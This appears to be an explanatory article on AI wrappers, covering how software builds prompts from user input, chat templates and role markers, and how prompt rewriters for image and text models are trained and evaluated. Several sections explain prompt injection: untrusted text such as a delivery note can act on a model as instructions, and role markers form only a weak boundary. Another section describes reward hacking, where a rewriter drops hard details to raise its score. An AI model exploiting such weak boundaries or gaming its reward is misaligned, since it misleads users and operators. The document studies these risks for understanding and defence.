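# AI wrappers: how software turns a user's request into a model prompt, and the security problems this creates

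## What a wrapper does between the user and the model

An AI wrapper is the software between a person and a trained AI model, which is called the underlying model. The wrapper takes what the person types, builds a different and usually longer text from it, sends that text to the model, and returns the model's output, often after checking it or acting on it. The term is best known as a slightly dismissive name for products that one company builds on another company's model, but it applies equally to model developers' own products. ChatGPT is a wrapper around OpenAI's models, just as a bank's help assistant or an image generator's input box is a wrapper around the model it uses.

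Users rarely see the full prompt a wrapper sends to the model. A ten-word question can be sent inside several pages of instructions, records and formatting that other people wrote, and the answer depends on those pages as well as the question.

### Tokens, prompts and interfaces

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of every possible next token. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each has its own number in a fixed vocabulary. In OpenAI's documentation for its downloadable gpt-oss models, the sentence "2 + 2 = 4." consists of eight tokens with the numbers 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13. To produce text, software runs the model, picks one token according to the probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. It repeats this with the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end.

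The prompt is the sequence of tokens from which the model starts. The prompt and the answer together must fit in the context window, which is the number of tokens the model can process at once. The model stores nothing between requests, so a chat product resends the earlier messages with each new one. When they no longer fit, the software has to shorten them or leave some out.

After its first training, on large collections of text, a model only continues the text it is given. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives examples of how such a "base model" responds. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may write the same question about Germany and then Italy instead of answering. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completed a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling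 law and a treaty on plant varieties. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of instructions and replies, which also teaches it the conversational format that wrappers rely on.

An API (application programming interface) is a fixed way for one program to send requests to another. Model developers use APIs to let other companies use their models without handing the models over. A first-party wrapper, such as ChatGPT, comes from the company that trained the model. A third-party wrapper comes from someone else, who sends text to the model through the API and builds a product on the replies. One model can serve many products of both kinds at once. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,200 applications from six hosting platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's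 Coze. They compare the instructions that define each application to the program logic of ordinary software, and the model to a general-purpose engine that executes it.

A third-party wrapper often sits on top of a first-party one. In an early version of the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) listed messages that it adds itself separately from messages by the "developer" of an application, and noted that this developer may also be OpenAI. The provider can therefore add text to a small company's prompt before the model receives it.

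The translation layer is the part of a wrapper that turns the user's input into the prompt. The rest of the wrapper displays, checks or blocks the model's answer and runs tools, which are ordinary programs (a search, a payment, a calendar entry) that the model can request but cannot run by itself. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses a broader unit. It groups the model, the prompts, the safety policies, the memory, the monitoring and the human operators into one "large language model system", because text that is harmless in a closed-off chatbot can be dangerous when the same model has permission to write to a database.

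### A refund request from start to finish

Suppose a shop called Larkfield sells kitchen goods and runs a support assistant on its website. Larkfield rents a model through an API instead of training its own, and it wrote the wrapper itself. A logged-in customer types that her kettle came with a cracked lid and asks for a refund.

The wrapper first fetches the customer's latest order from the shop's database, a step that engineers call retrieval. The record holds the item, the price, the delivery date and a delivery note that the customer typed at the checkout. The wrapper then adds its system prompt, the instructions that Larkfield wrote once and that go before every customer's message. It also adds a description of the only available tool, a program that issues refunds. Finally, a chat template, the underlying model's fixed format, joins the pieces into one sequence. The table shows the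 result from top to bottom, with the template's markers described in words.

| Text in the prompt | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| (marker that opens the system part) | The model's developer, through the chat template |
| You help customers of Larkfield. Refund faulty goods within 30 days of delivery. Do not discuss other customers. | Larkfield, as its system prompt |
| Tool: refund. Needs an order number and an amount. | Larkfield |
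| (markers that close the system part and open the user's part) | The model's developer, through the chat template |
| Order 4471: kettle, £38, delivered 2 October. | Larkfield's database |
| Delivery note: leave it with the neighbour at number 12. | The customer, at the checkout |
| My kettle came with a cracked lid. Can I have my money back? | The customer, just now |
| (markers that close the user's part and open the assistant's) | The model's developer, through the chat template |

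The wrapper sends only the left-hand column. Two of its rows, the customer's message and the delivery note, are untrusted text, meaning text that the wrapper's operator did not write. If the assistant also searched the web or opened emails, the text it retrieved would be untrusted too.

Larkfield has put the order record in the user's part of the prompt, though the customer did not send it. This design choice is common enough that OpenAI described the user role in 2024 as partly "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

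The model first outputs a short formatted request to run the refund tool for order 4471 and £38, rather than a reply to the customer. Larkfield's code checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and that the amount does not exceed the price, then pays the refund. The wrapper adds the tool's result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This time the model writes two sentences telling the customer that the money is on its way. An output check scans those sentences for problems, such as another customer's address, before the website displays them.

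Working applications follow the same loop. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, built a document assistant to test attack detectors. Its code fills a template with system instructions, tool descriptions and the user's prompt, in that order. It then runs any tool the model calls, appends the result and resends the full prompt. When gpt-oss calls a tool, it ends the call with a special stop token. The software must then halt the model, run the tool and add the result to the prompt under the tool's name.

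OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss also specifies which of the model's earlier working notes to send back. The software should keep the notes in the prompt after a tool call, because the model needs them to continue, and drop them from later prompts once the model has given a final answer. The model therefore has access only to the earlier work that the wrapper sends back.

### Chat templates and roles

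Every message in a chat prompt has a role, which labels its source. The usual roles are system for standing instructions, user for the person's input and assistant for the model's replies, with another for tool output. In gpt-oss, the system role is split in two. A system message holds the current date, the date the training data ends and how much reasoning the model should do, while a developer message holds what most people call the system prompt.

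An early model might respond to "What is 1+1?" with another sum, so people typed "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it to make a reply the most likely continuation. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces today's roles to this trick. Developers later replaced the typed words with markers that software inserts. Many of these markers are special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure instead of linguistic content. In gpt-oss, special tokens share one numbered list with the tokens for ordinary text, where 200006 opens a message, 200007 closes it, and 17 is the digit 2.

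This did not produce a common standard. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the formats of five small chat models. Four use special markers, which vary in design from tags to square brackets, and the fifth, DeepSeek-7B-Chat, still uses the plain words "User" and "Assistant". Even models built from the same base model can use different markers. *Chat templates*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, shows this with Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B.

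A chat template is a small program that the developer ships with the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The program goes through the list of messages and puts the right markers around each. The example Lambert prints also raises an error if user and assistant messages don't alternate. At the end, the template usually adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because without it some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

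Software can also write the first words of the model's reply, such as the opening of a structured data record, and have the model continue from there. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* shows a formatted chat about buying shoes in which the assistant's part already begins with an empty reasoning section. Such text has the assistant's label although the model did not write it, so role labels do not always show who wrote what.

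Companies that use a model through an API seldom deal with this formatting, because they send a list of messages with roles and the provider applies the template. Those who run a downloaded model can use the wrong template, and the mistake is hard to notice because the answers get worse without any error message. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) explains the damage as a distribution shift, in which the software supplies conversations in a different format from the one the developer trained the model on. The company's current documentation warns of "drastically worse performance" with the wrong markers, and OpenAI warns that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" outside its own format. Neither warning includes measurements.

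Applying the model's own template, rather than none, has raised accuracy in some measurements and lowered it in others. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) tested question answering with varying numbers of documents in the prompt. In one set of results, the template raised accuracy from 14.62% to 67.53% when the prompt held no documents, and lowered it from 67.93% to 35.15% when it held fourteen. Part of the harm came from the test's limit on answer length. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, was less accurate with the template, and more than half of its wrong answers were cut short because it began with an introductory phrase and ran out of room. Llama 3 with its template and a changed length limit reached 77.74% without documents and 80.77% with fourteen.

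*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that the native template lowered accuracy on all six models in its experiments. One of its benchmarks is very different from a conversation because the model writes nothing and is scored only on its most probable answer letter. Neither work tested a wrong template in a chat product, so neither refutes the toolmakers' advice. But they do show that changing only the markers can move accuracy by more than fifty percentage points.

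### One sequence of tokens

On the wrapper's side of the API, it is clear who wrote each piece of text. Larkfield's code took the delivery note from one place and the system prompt from another, so it could keep them separate. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens and cannot separate them this way. The markers are tokens in that sequence too, and they influence the output only through the associations the model formed in training.

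The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of two language models, shows how little a marker means before a model is trained on it. The developers added new marker tokens for conversations and gave each a random embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network. Those embeddings stayed unchanged through the first stage of training. In the larger model, the mismatch with ordinary tokens destabilised later training so badly that the developers changed their method. They now start each marker from the average embedding of the word fragments in its name and let it adjust for a hundred steps before the main work begins.

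Role markers get their effect from training on conversations in the template's format. The objective is still to predict the next token, but developers usually don't score the model's predictions of the user's messages, so it is trained only to produce replies. Lambert proposes an exercise in which a reader trains a base model with about a billion parameters this way and prints its answers every 50 steps. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps, it answers briefly and stops.

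Developers also try to train models to rank instructions by role. For gpt-oss, the order from highest to lowest is system, developer, user, assistant, tool, and the model should follow the higher role when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the same idea for its models generally, with each instruction assigned an authority level and the model told to put higher levels first. Training makes this behavior more likely, but nothing in the sequence of tokens enforces it. Database programmers can stop a customer's input from running as a command by keeping commands and data apart. Gakh and Bahsi point out that this remedy transfers badly to prompts because instructions and data are both ordinary human language. Without that separation, untrusted text can act on the model as instructions, which is called prompt injection.

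Ye and colleagues measured how strongly the markers register inside four models. They took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each one in the markers of five different roles in turn, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which role surrounded a token. Because the text was the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. When they applied the probe to real conversations, a passage's style affected its score more than its markers did. In gpt-oss-20b, passages written in the model's own reasoning style scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text. In a larger test across the four models, text written by real users but marked as tool output still scored between 76% and 88% as user text.

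The finding covers models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. The method assumes that a role corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, and the researchers' evidence for this is indirect. Markers do have some effect. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that changing only the role around a passage, with the text identical to the last byte, affects whether models explicitly flag an error in it. The two results are consistent if a marker is one cue among several and its effect varies by task and by model. Such a marker would be a weaker boundary between trusted and untrusted input than programmers normally expect.

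### The notation and the layer's four operations

Two short equations describe the whole path:

p = W(u, c)

y = M(p)

Here u is the user's input, and c is the added context, such as the order record. W is the translation layer, which contains fixed wording, including the system prompt. W produces the prompt p, and the model M produces the output y from p. Because software picks tokens partly by chance, the same p can give a different y each time. After the refund tool runs, the wrapper adds its result to c and goes through both equations again.

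Neither u nor c appears in the second equation, so the model has no access to anything W leaves out of p. If two different pairs of u and c produce the same p, the model cannot tell them apart. This can happen with Larkfield's prompt. The label "Delivery note:" is plain text, so a customer who left the note field empty at checkout could type the same line at the start of her chat message. Her prompt would then be identical, token for token, to one in which the note came from the checkout field.

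W can perform four operations to produce p, and products combine them freely. The simplest is filling a template, in which the operator writes fixed text with gaps and code inserts the user's words and the context. The user's words appear unchanged in p. Larkfield's layer works this way. Its template determines what text goes in and in what order, while the separate chat template determines the markers around that text. In this case, the two templates come from different companies. Many of the early applications that Yang and colleagues describe consisted of little more than a system prompt in front of each query.

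A rewriter is a language model inside the translation layer that replaces the user's wording with a new prompt, so the underlying model may receive none of the original words. For example, an image generator can turn a request for a fox in the snow into a paragraph about light, fur and camera angle.

To add context, the wrapper chooses c. This may be just today's date, which the model has no other way of getting, or a set of documents the wrapper found by searching for the user's question. In the second case c depends on u, so rewording the question can change which documents go into the prompt.

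Filtering removes material from the prompt or stops the request before M runs. LLM Guard, one of three open-source detection programs that Gakh and Bahsi tested, has input scanners for this purpose. It also has output scanners, which examine the user's prompt together with the model's response. Larkfield's output check is similar to these output scanners and lies outside W, since it acts on y. LLM Guard's input scanners examine only what the user has typed, so if Larkfield installed one, the delivery note would still reach the model unscanned.

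## How rewriting models are built and trained

Some models work best with prompts that few people would type, so developers let a rewriter replace the user's words. OpenAI's 2023 image generator DALL-E 3 is an early, well-documented case. It needed a rewriter because of its training data.

### Long captions and short requests

Developers train an image generator on pictures paired with captions. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023) argued that such models ignored or confused parts of a prompt because the captions were bad. People who describe a picture usually name its subject and leave out the background, the number and position of objects, and any writing in the image. Text from the web can be worse, as with one photograph of a bathtub whose text named only a plumbing retailer's website.

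To build DALL-E 3, researchers first trained a captioner, a language model that describes an image from a compressed version of it. For an image of a bathtub, it wrote a paragraph that mentioned the wooden wall, three pendant lights, a window and a potted plant. The researchers recaptioned their whole dataset this way and tested several mixtures of machine-written and original captions. A higher share of machine-written captions gave better results each time, so they trained DALL-E 3 on 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones.

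A model trained like this also learns the form of its captions. Betker and colleagues give the example of a model that works badly on any prompt without a leading space because all its training text started with one. DALL-E 3 had learned from long paragraphs, so a five-word request fell outside its training distribution, the range of inputs its training covered. The researchers therefore had the language model GPT-4 expand short captions into long ones, which they called "upsampling".

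The instructions to GPT-4 fit on a page. GPT-4 must write a single description of 15 to 80 words per request. If the user wants to change an earlier picture, it should rework the whole description instead of making it longer. In the sample exchange that follows, "a man holding a sword" becomes a pale, long-haired figure in a dark forest with a blade that glows blue. When the user asks for red light, the new description has the same scene with a red blade.

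Expansion could also clarify a request. One test prompt was barely readable because of misspellings, and GPT-4 turned it into a clear description of a small boat on a lake. Another described paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter. GPT-4 specified who holds which object, which a fairly small image model might otherwise get wrong.

But a rewriter can't give the image model an ability it lacks. The captioner was unreliable about where objects were and tended to invent plant species, and DALL-E 3 inherited both faults. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an openly available image generator, makes the general point that rewriting can't recover information the captions never contained.

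### Rewriters in commercial products

Companies could also use DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft's documentation page *Prompt transformation* shows a request and its rewritten text. The developer sends "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" and asks for one square image. A language model rewrites the prompt, following a system message about quality and safety. Content filters check the prompt and, where applicable, the image. The response includes the new text in a field named revised_prompt.

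The revised prompt has 86 words in four sentences. The first keeps the medium and subject the user requested and makes the painting "soft and vivid". The other three add a setting sun and the Space Needle, then high-rise buildings, parks, the water of Puget Sound and the snow-covered peak of Mount Rainier, and finally a play of light and shadow. The landmarks are a safe guess for a picture of Seattle's skyline, but the sunset is more arbitrary. A user who had imagined a rainy morning would have to ask for it in a new request.

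Trying the same six words again could also give a different result, because chance affects both the rewriter and the image model. Developers could not turn off or adjust this rewriter, which also made safety edits. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 on 4 March 2026 and now directs developers to OpenAI's GPT-image models. Microsoft's documentation keeps the Seattle example but limits prompt rewriting to models that return a revised_prompt field.

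Google lets developers turn off its prompt rewriters. A March 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* lists three versions of the image generator Imagen 4 and one of Imagen 3 for which rewriting is on by default. Google warns that turning it off may affect image quality and how closely the images match the request, but gives no measurements. In its example, a developer asks for two Van Gogh-style oil paintings of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat. The rewriter writes a separate prompt for each painting, one with a tuxedo and the other with a suit with a black jacket.

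The API returns the revised prompt only if the original has fewer than 30 words, so someone who writes a longer prompt cannot see whether or how the rewriter changed it. In Google's web console, however, a user can request a rewrite and edit it before generating the image.

A rewriter based on Google's Gemini model adds details such as camera movements and sound effects to prompts for the video generator Veo. A June 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* lists only Veo 2 as having this rewriter on by default. The rewriter has the same 30-word limit as Imagen's.

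ChatGPT's deep research feature searches the web and writes a report. OpenAI's *Deep research* described in June 2026 how the feature rewrites text requests. An intermediate model, such as GPT-4.1, first asks the user about goals, preferences and limits, then combines the request and the answers into a more detailed prompt. Only this prompt goes to the research model, which can take tens of minutes to finish.

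This sequence begins by asking the user for missing details, whereas the image rewriters guess at them. Answering a question takes the user a few seconds, much less time than is lost if a long search goes in the wrong direction. The ChatGPT wrapper performs the first two steps. When a developer calls the same research model through the API, the model skips them and starts work on whatever text it receives. OpenAI suggests that developers add both steps themselves unless their prompts are already detailed enough.

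### Instructing a general model

The simplest way to build a rewriter is to give a general language model written instructions, as OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-4. This needs no training, and the operator can change the rewriter by editing the instructions. The results depend heavily on the model. In *APE*, a study from NVIDIA and the University of Michigan, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested small open models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as rewriters and found that they usually made the generated images worse.

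In one of their examples, the test prompt described a bus without naming it, as a large vehicle that carries the public along a fixed route for a fare. The untrained rewriter turned this into "a large, modern sedan". Another prompt asked for a cactus astronaut with a sentence written on its helmet. The rewritten version included the space suit and the distant Earth but left out the sentence, so the image model never received the words it was supposed to draw.

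*Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) calls such changes drift and sorts them by what the rewriter removes or contradicts: an object, an attribute, a number, a relation or a style. The sedan is an example of entity drift. Under these definitions, extra detail compatible with the request is not drift, so Seattle's sunset would not count.

Stronger models and better instructions both improve rewriting. In the Boogu Team's comparisons, larger reasoning models generally produced better rewrites, although one with 122 billion parameters did worse than one with 27 billion. The team also found that a badly structured system prompt held back even a strong model. Its rewriter has separate instructions for known weaknesses of image generators. If a user asks for a picture of the result of 7 × 8, the rewriter should work out the number first, and for a picture of five apples,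 it should describe each apple and its position.

Huang and colleagues also divided the work into several steps. A router chooses which of ten aspects of the picture, such as lighting or style, need more detail. Separate rewriters then handle the chosen aspects, and a composer joins the results into one prompt. With small models, this arrangement beat a single pass even before any training. With the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, it sometimes did worse, perhaps because each extra step can lose or distort part of a clear request.

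### Training on pairs of prompts

Developers can also train a rewriter on examples of original prompts and improved versions. Improved versions are hard to find because people rarely write the same request twice, once badly and once well. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, derived them from data that developers of chat models had collected for a different purpose. Each example in this data has a prompt and two answers, one that people (or, in some datasets, an AI model) preferred and one that they rejected.

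The researchers took about 14,000 examples from four public datasets, each containing a prompt, a preferred answer and a less preferred one. For each example, they had ChatGPT compare the two answers and rewrite the prompt to ask for whatever made the preferred answer better. If people preferred an answer because it gave concrete steps, for instance, the new prompt would ask for concrete steps. They then trained Llama 2 7B Chat to produce the improved prompt from the original alone, without any answers to compare. The resulting rewriter works with models that are available only through an API, because it doesn't need access to their weights. In the researchers' own tests, it improved the answers of every model they tried, including GPT-4.

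Cheng and colleagues describe using rules to remove faulty pairs, such as those in the wrong format. They don't describe running each improved prompt to check that it leads to a better answer, so the rewriter learns from ChatGPT's predictions of what would help.

*PromptEnhancer* (2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, closed this gap for images with human labour. A captioning model wrote 2.26 million short descriptions from a pool of 3.26 million pictures, to stand in for users' prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote several detailed versions of each prompt it was given, along with its reasoning. Automatic checks for lost or altered meaning cut one million examples to 611,921. Professional annotators then compared the images produced from each version and chose the best version, which left 485,119 examples. The prompts still only imitate users' requests, which may be vaguer or stranger than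 a short description of a finished picture.

### Training on the output

Many different rewrites of one request can be good, so matching a single model answer is an imperfect goal. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring what the underlying model produces. With u for the user's input, p for the prompt and M for the underlying model, as before, the aim is to

maximise E[R(u, M(p))], with p drawn from π(· | u).

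Here π is the rewriter, which assigns a probability to every possible prompt given u. R is the reward, a number that measures how well the output serves the user's request, and E is the average over many requests and over the randomness in both models. Training changes only π, not the underlying model.

Both PromptEnhancer and APE use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each request, the rewriter produces a group of different prompts, the image model turns each into a picture, and a scoring model rates the pictures. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four rewrites score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their adjusted scores are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The algorithm updates the rewriter's weights to make the two prompts with positive adjusted scores more likely and the other two less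 likely, then repeats the process with new requests.

Tencent's group built a scoring model for this, the AlignEvaluator, which covers 24 points on which image generators often fail, in six categories. The points include negation (a bowl of noodles without scallions), counting, and pronouns (whether "it" refers to the ball or the table). The AlignEvaluator combines its results on these points into one number for GRPO. Huang and colleagues instead used existing scoring models. Two predict which images people prefer, and a third measures the similarity between an image and a text. After training, their rewriter kept the whole description of the bus and added passengers and a fare sticker, but it still didn't use the word "bus".

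One score for a whole paragraph gives little information about which phrase helped. *SCOPE* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the rewriter mark where each phrase begins and ends, so that "three red apples" counts as a unit. All tokens in a phrase then share one weight, which depends on how far their average probability has moved since an earlier version of the rewriter. This gives phrases different shares of the score without requiring extra images.

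The approach depends on including u in R. Suppose a developer instead rewarded R(p, M(p)), the match between the picture and the rewritten prompt. A sharp picture of a sedan would then score perfectly, because the rewritten prompt specified a sedan. The rewriter could raise its score by leaving out details that are hard for the image model to draw, such as lettering, exact numbers and unusual positions. Because this reward doesn't depend on u, the same prompt would maximise it for every user. In the extreme case, the rewriter could answer every request with one easy prompt, perhaps a red ball on a white table. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which would probably prevent the extreme case, but the reward would still favour dropping difficult details.

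This is an example of reward hacking, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as scoring better on an imperfect measure of a goal while getting worse at the goal itself. Judging a rewriter only by the beauty of its images carries a similar risk. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, rewriting prompts with the smallest untrained rewriter raised the images' aesthetic score but lowered their scores for matching the text and for human preference.

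PromptEnhancer's reward uses the user's prompt, as it should. But its developers trained the AlignEvaluator on images paired with rewritten prompts, so it may be less accurate on the short user prompts it scores in use. Jiao and colleagues don't make clear which prompt their reward uses. Their formula includes the user's prompt, but they describe the evaluator as scoring the image against the "cleaned prompt", a term they otherwise use for the rewrite without its phrase markers.

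The same choice arises when researchers evaluate a finished system. For one automatic test of DALL-E 3, Betker and colleagues generated images from expanded prompts and had a model judge them against the original short prompts. In their human test of prompt following, the raters saw the expanded prompt. That test measured how well DALL-E 3 followed GPT-4's text, so it would have missed any case in which GPT-4 misread the request.

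Even with the right u, the reward covers only what the user wrote down. The judge in the automatic test was told to ignore objects that the original prompt did not mention. This makes sense for checking whether the requested things are present, but it also lets a rewriter add a sunset or a mountain without penalty.

### Optimising one fixed prompt

All of these rewriters run on every request. Other methods improve a single prompt before the product launches, and the wrapper then sends that same text every time. Larkfield, the kitchen shop, could improve its system prompt this way. Its customers' messages would still reach the model unchanged, and its staff could read and test the new wording before anyone used it.

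*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates prompt improvement. The developer supplies a simple starting prompt, a set of example tasks and a way of scoring the results. GEPA runs the prompt on a few tasks and records the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any written feedback, such as an error message from a program that failed to run. A language model reads these records, identifies what went wrong and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool of candidates and tests it on a larger set.

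To choose a prompt to build on in the next round, GEPA finds the prompts that achieve the top score on at least one task, discards any that another candidate makes redundant, and picks among the rest at random. Prompts that lead on more tasks are more likely to be picked. Always building on the prompt with the best average can leave the search stuck where no small change helps. Random selection lets a prompt that is mediocre overall but solves one hard problem contribute to later prompts. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average. Training a model with GRPO can take tens of thousands of trial runs, and the researchers report that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer.

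One example starts from a single line that tells a model to produce a search query from a question and a summary of what an earlier search found. The optimised version is about a page long. It tells the model to look for what the first search missed and not merely rephrase the question. If the summary covers a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the new query should name the region. The prompt is fixed, but the model it instructs writes a new query for each request, so the two approaches can work together.

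Fixed prompts suit a product with one well-defined task and a clear measure of success. *EXECTUNE* (Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon's cloud division, argues that fixed prompts may be inadequate when tasks vary or users need personalised responses. An image generator's users might want a logo, a portrait or a physics poster, and no fixed prompt can contain the details of all three. Research on fixed prompts is still active. *AdaGEPA* (2026), which builds on GEPA, cites at least four other 2026 papers on prompt optimisation.

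### The rule that a rewriter should do no harm

The Boogu Team proposes a minimum standard for any rewriter, which is that its result should never be worse than the result of leaving the prompt alone. In symbols, for every request u,

E[R(u, M(p))] ≥ E[R(u, M(u))],

where M(u) is the output for the user's own words. The team's way of meeting the standard is to leave clear and complete prompts essentially unchanged. It compares such a rewriter to a translator, who steps in only when the meaning is unclear, and contrasts this with an "enhancer" that expands everything. Its own example of a justified change is the request "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster". This leaves the layout, colours and wording open, so the rewriter specifies a title, three sections and an illustration for each law.

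The team writes that under this principle rewriting "can only help and never hurt". That is true of a rewriter that meets the standard, but telling it to leave clear prompts alone doesn't guarantee that it will, because it can misjudge which prompts are clear. A prompt that is clear to a person can also be a poor input for the model. For example, "A bird scaring a scarecrow" is clear, but it was too short to resemble the captions DALL-E 3 was trained on.

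Models also differ in what makes a good input. The Boogu Team points out that developers caption training images in different styles, so a rewriter made for one image model can produce unsuitable prompts for another. This is hard to reconcile with *PromptEnhancer*, which presents its rewriter as suitable for any image model. Jiao and colleagues tried a rewriter made for the model Z-Image on three other models, without further training. It lowered all three models' scores on one benchmark but raised two models' scores on another.

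Ordinary reinforcement learning does not enforce the standard either, because it maximises an average over many requests, and large gains on vague prompts can outweigh losses on good ones. Lingam and colleagues add a penalty for such losses. They train a small model to write a strategy, which a larger commercial model receives along with the original question. If the larger model does worse with the strategy than without it, the small model loses reward in proportion to the difference. This discourages strategies that make answers worse during training but cannot rule them out on a new question.

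Jiao and colleagues include the user's original prompt in each training group of eight. When the original scores below a set threshold, the method rewards each rewrite for its improvement over that score. Above the threshold, where prompts least need rewriting, it compares the rewrites only with one another. If the original scores 0.95, above the threshold, and the rewrites average 0.75, a rewrite that scores 0.80 counts as a success even though the user would have been better off with the original.

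An operator could instead apply the rule to each request as it arrives, by generating one output from the original prompt and one from the rewrite and keeping the better one. This roughly doubles the computation needed for generation and requires a scoring model that can choose reliably between the outputs. For image editing, Huang and colleagues use a method that needs less computation, in which the router passes on an instruction unchanged if it classifies it as already explicit.

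## When rewriting improves results and when it makes them worse

A rewriter is useful only if the underlying model does better with the revised prompt than with the user's own words. For a request u, the gain is

G(u) = E[Q(M(W(u, c)))] − E[Q(M(u))].

Here Q is the quality of an output, and E is the average over the randomness in the rewriter and the model. The Boogu Team's do-no-harm rule requires G(u) to be at least zero for every request. Researchers usually report the average gain over a test set instead.

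Most tests compare the output with the written request, because a benchmark prompt has no user whose intent could be checked. Real users often have something more specific in mind than they write, such as one particular picture. Let T be this target.

### Gains on benchmark prompts

DrawBench is a set of prompts that exposes common failures of image generators. Betker and colleagues used DALL-E 3 to generate four images for each DrawBench prompt and asked GPT-V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, whether each image was correct. They then repeated the test using prompts that GPT-4 had expanded, but still judged the images against the short originals. The share of correct images rose from 70.4% to 81.0%.

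The long prompts helped other image models much less. DALL-E 2 went from 49.0% to 52.4%, and Stable Diffusion XL from 46.9% to 51.1%. Part of DALL-E 3's larger gain may therefore come from fixing a weakness that its training on long captions created. GPT-V was also an imperfect judge. It did no better than chance on some tasks, including counting objects.

For text, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to original and rewritten prompts on four test sets. Averaged over the sets, the rewritten prompts' wins exceeded their losses by 22.0 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10.1 for GPT-4 and 8.8 for Anthropic's Claude 2. GPT-4's average depends heavily on one test set, where the margin was 28 points, compared with between 2 and 6.3 on the other three.

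These margins don't show how often the original prompt did better. With GPT-4 as the underlying model, the judge preferred the answer to the rewritten prompt in about 43% of comparisons and the answer to the original in about 33%, a margin of 10 points. The rest were ties. Some of the rewritten prompts' losses are probably due to chance, since even two answers to the same prompt differ in quality.

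*PromptEnhancer* tested a prompt rewriter with Tencent's image generator HunyuanImage 2.1. Rewriting raised accuracy by an average of 5.1 percentage points over 24 categories. Accuracy improved in 20 categories, stayed the same in two and fell by less than one point in two. The largest gains were 17.3 points for resemblance (such as a lake shaped like a guitar), 17.2 for impossible scenes and 15.0 for counting. Artistic style gained only 0.9 points.

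The benchmark has 6,687 prompts and uses the same 24 categories as the scoring model used to train the rewriter, so a good result is more likely than on an independent test. Many of the prompts were long, and the English ones averaged around 500 characters. Rewriting can therefore help even with a detailed request if the image model has trouble with its wording.

### Short prompts, long prompts and edits

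Huang and colleagues tested short and long prompts separately on four image models. The table gives each image model's scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, for the original prompts and for versions rewritten by two language models. One is Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the multi-step process of router, rewriters and composer. The other is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that the researchers trained for the same process.

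| Image model | Short: original | Short: Gemini | Short: trained Qwen3 | Long: original | Long: Gemini | Long: trained Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 74.9 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| Z-Image-turbo | 69.3 | 75.0 | 83.6 | 81.7 | 76.7 | 85.1 |
| FLUX.2-klein-4B | 74.9 | 82.6 | 80.4 | 84.6 | 83.9 | 85.4 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 80.6 | 85.5 | 84.6 | 87.9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |

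Both rewriters, Gemini and the trained Qwen3 model, improved every score on short prompts by between 4 and 14 points. On long prompts, Gemini lowered all four scores, and Qwen3 raised three slightly and lowered one. The image models already did better on long prompts, which left less room for improvement but does not explain why some scores fell.

The multi-step process may partly explain the lower scores on long prompts. When Gemini rewrote each prompt in a single pass for Z-Image-turbo, the score on long prompts stayed at 81.7, and the score on short prompts rose only from 69.3 to 69.5. In this case, the multi-step process raised the score more on short prompts but lowered it on long ones.

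A bad rewriter can lower scores far more than a good one raises them. Before training, the same Qwen3 model cut FLUX.2-klein-9B's score on short prompts from 80.6 to 47.8 but raised Z-Image-turbo's score from 69.3 to 72.2. An operator who had tested it only with Z-Image-turbo would have thought it safe.

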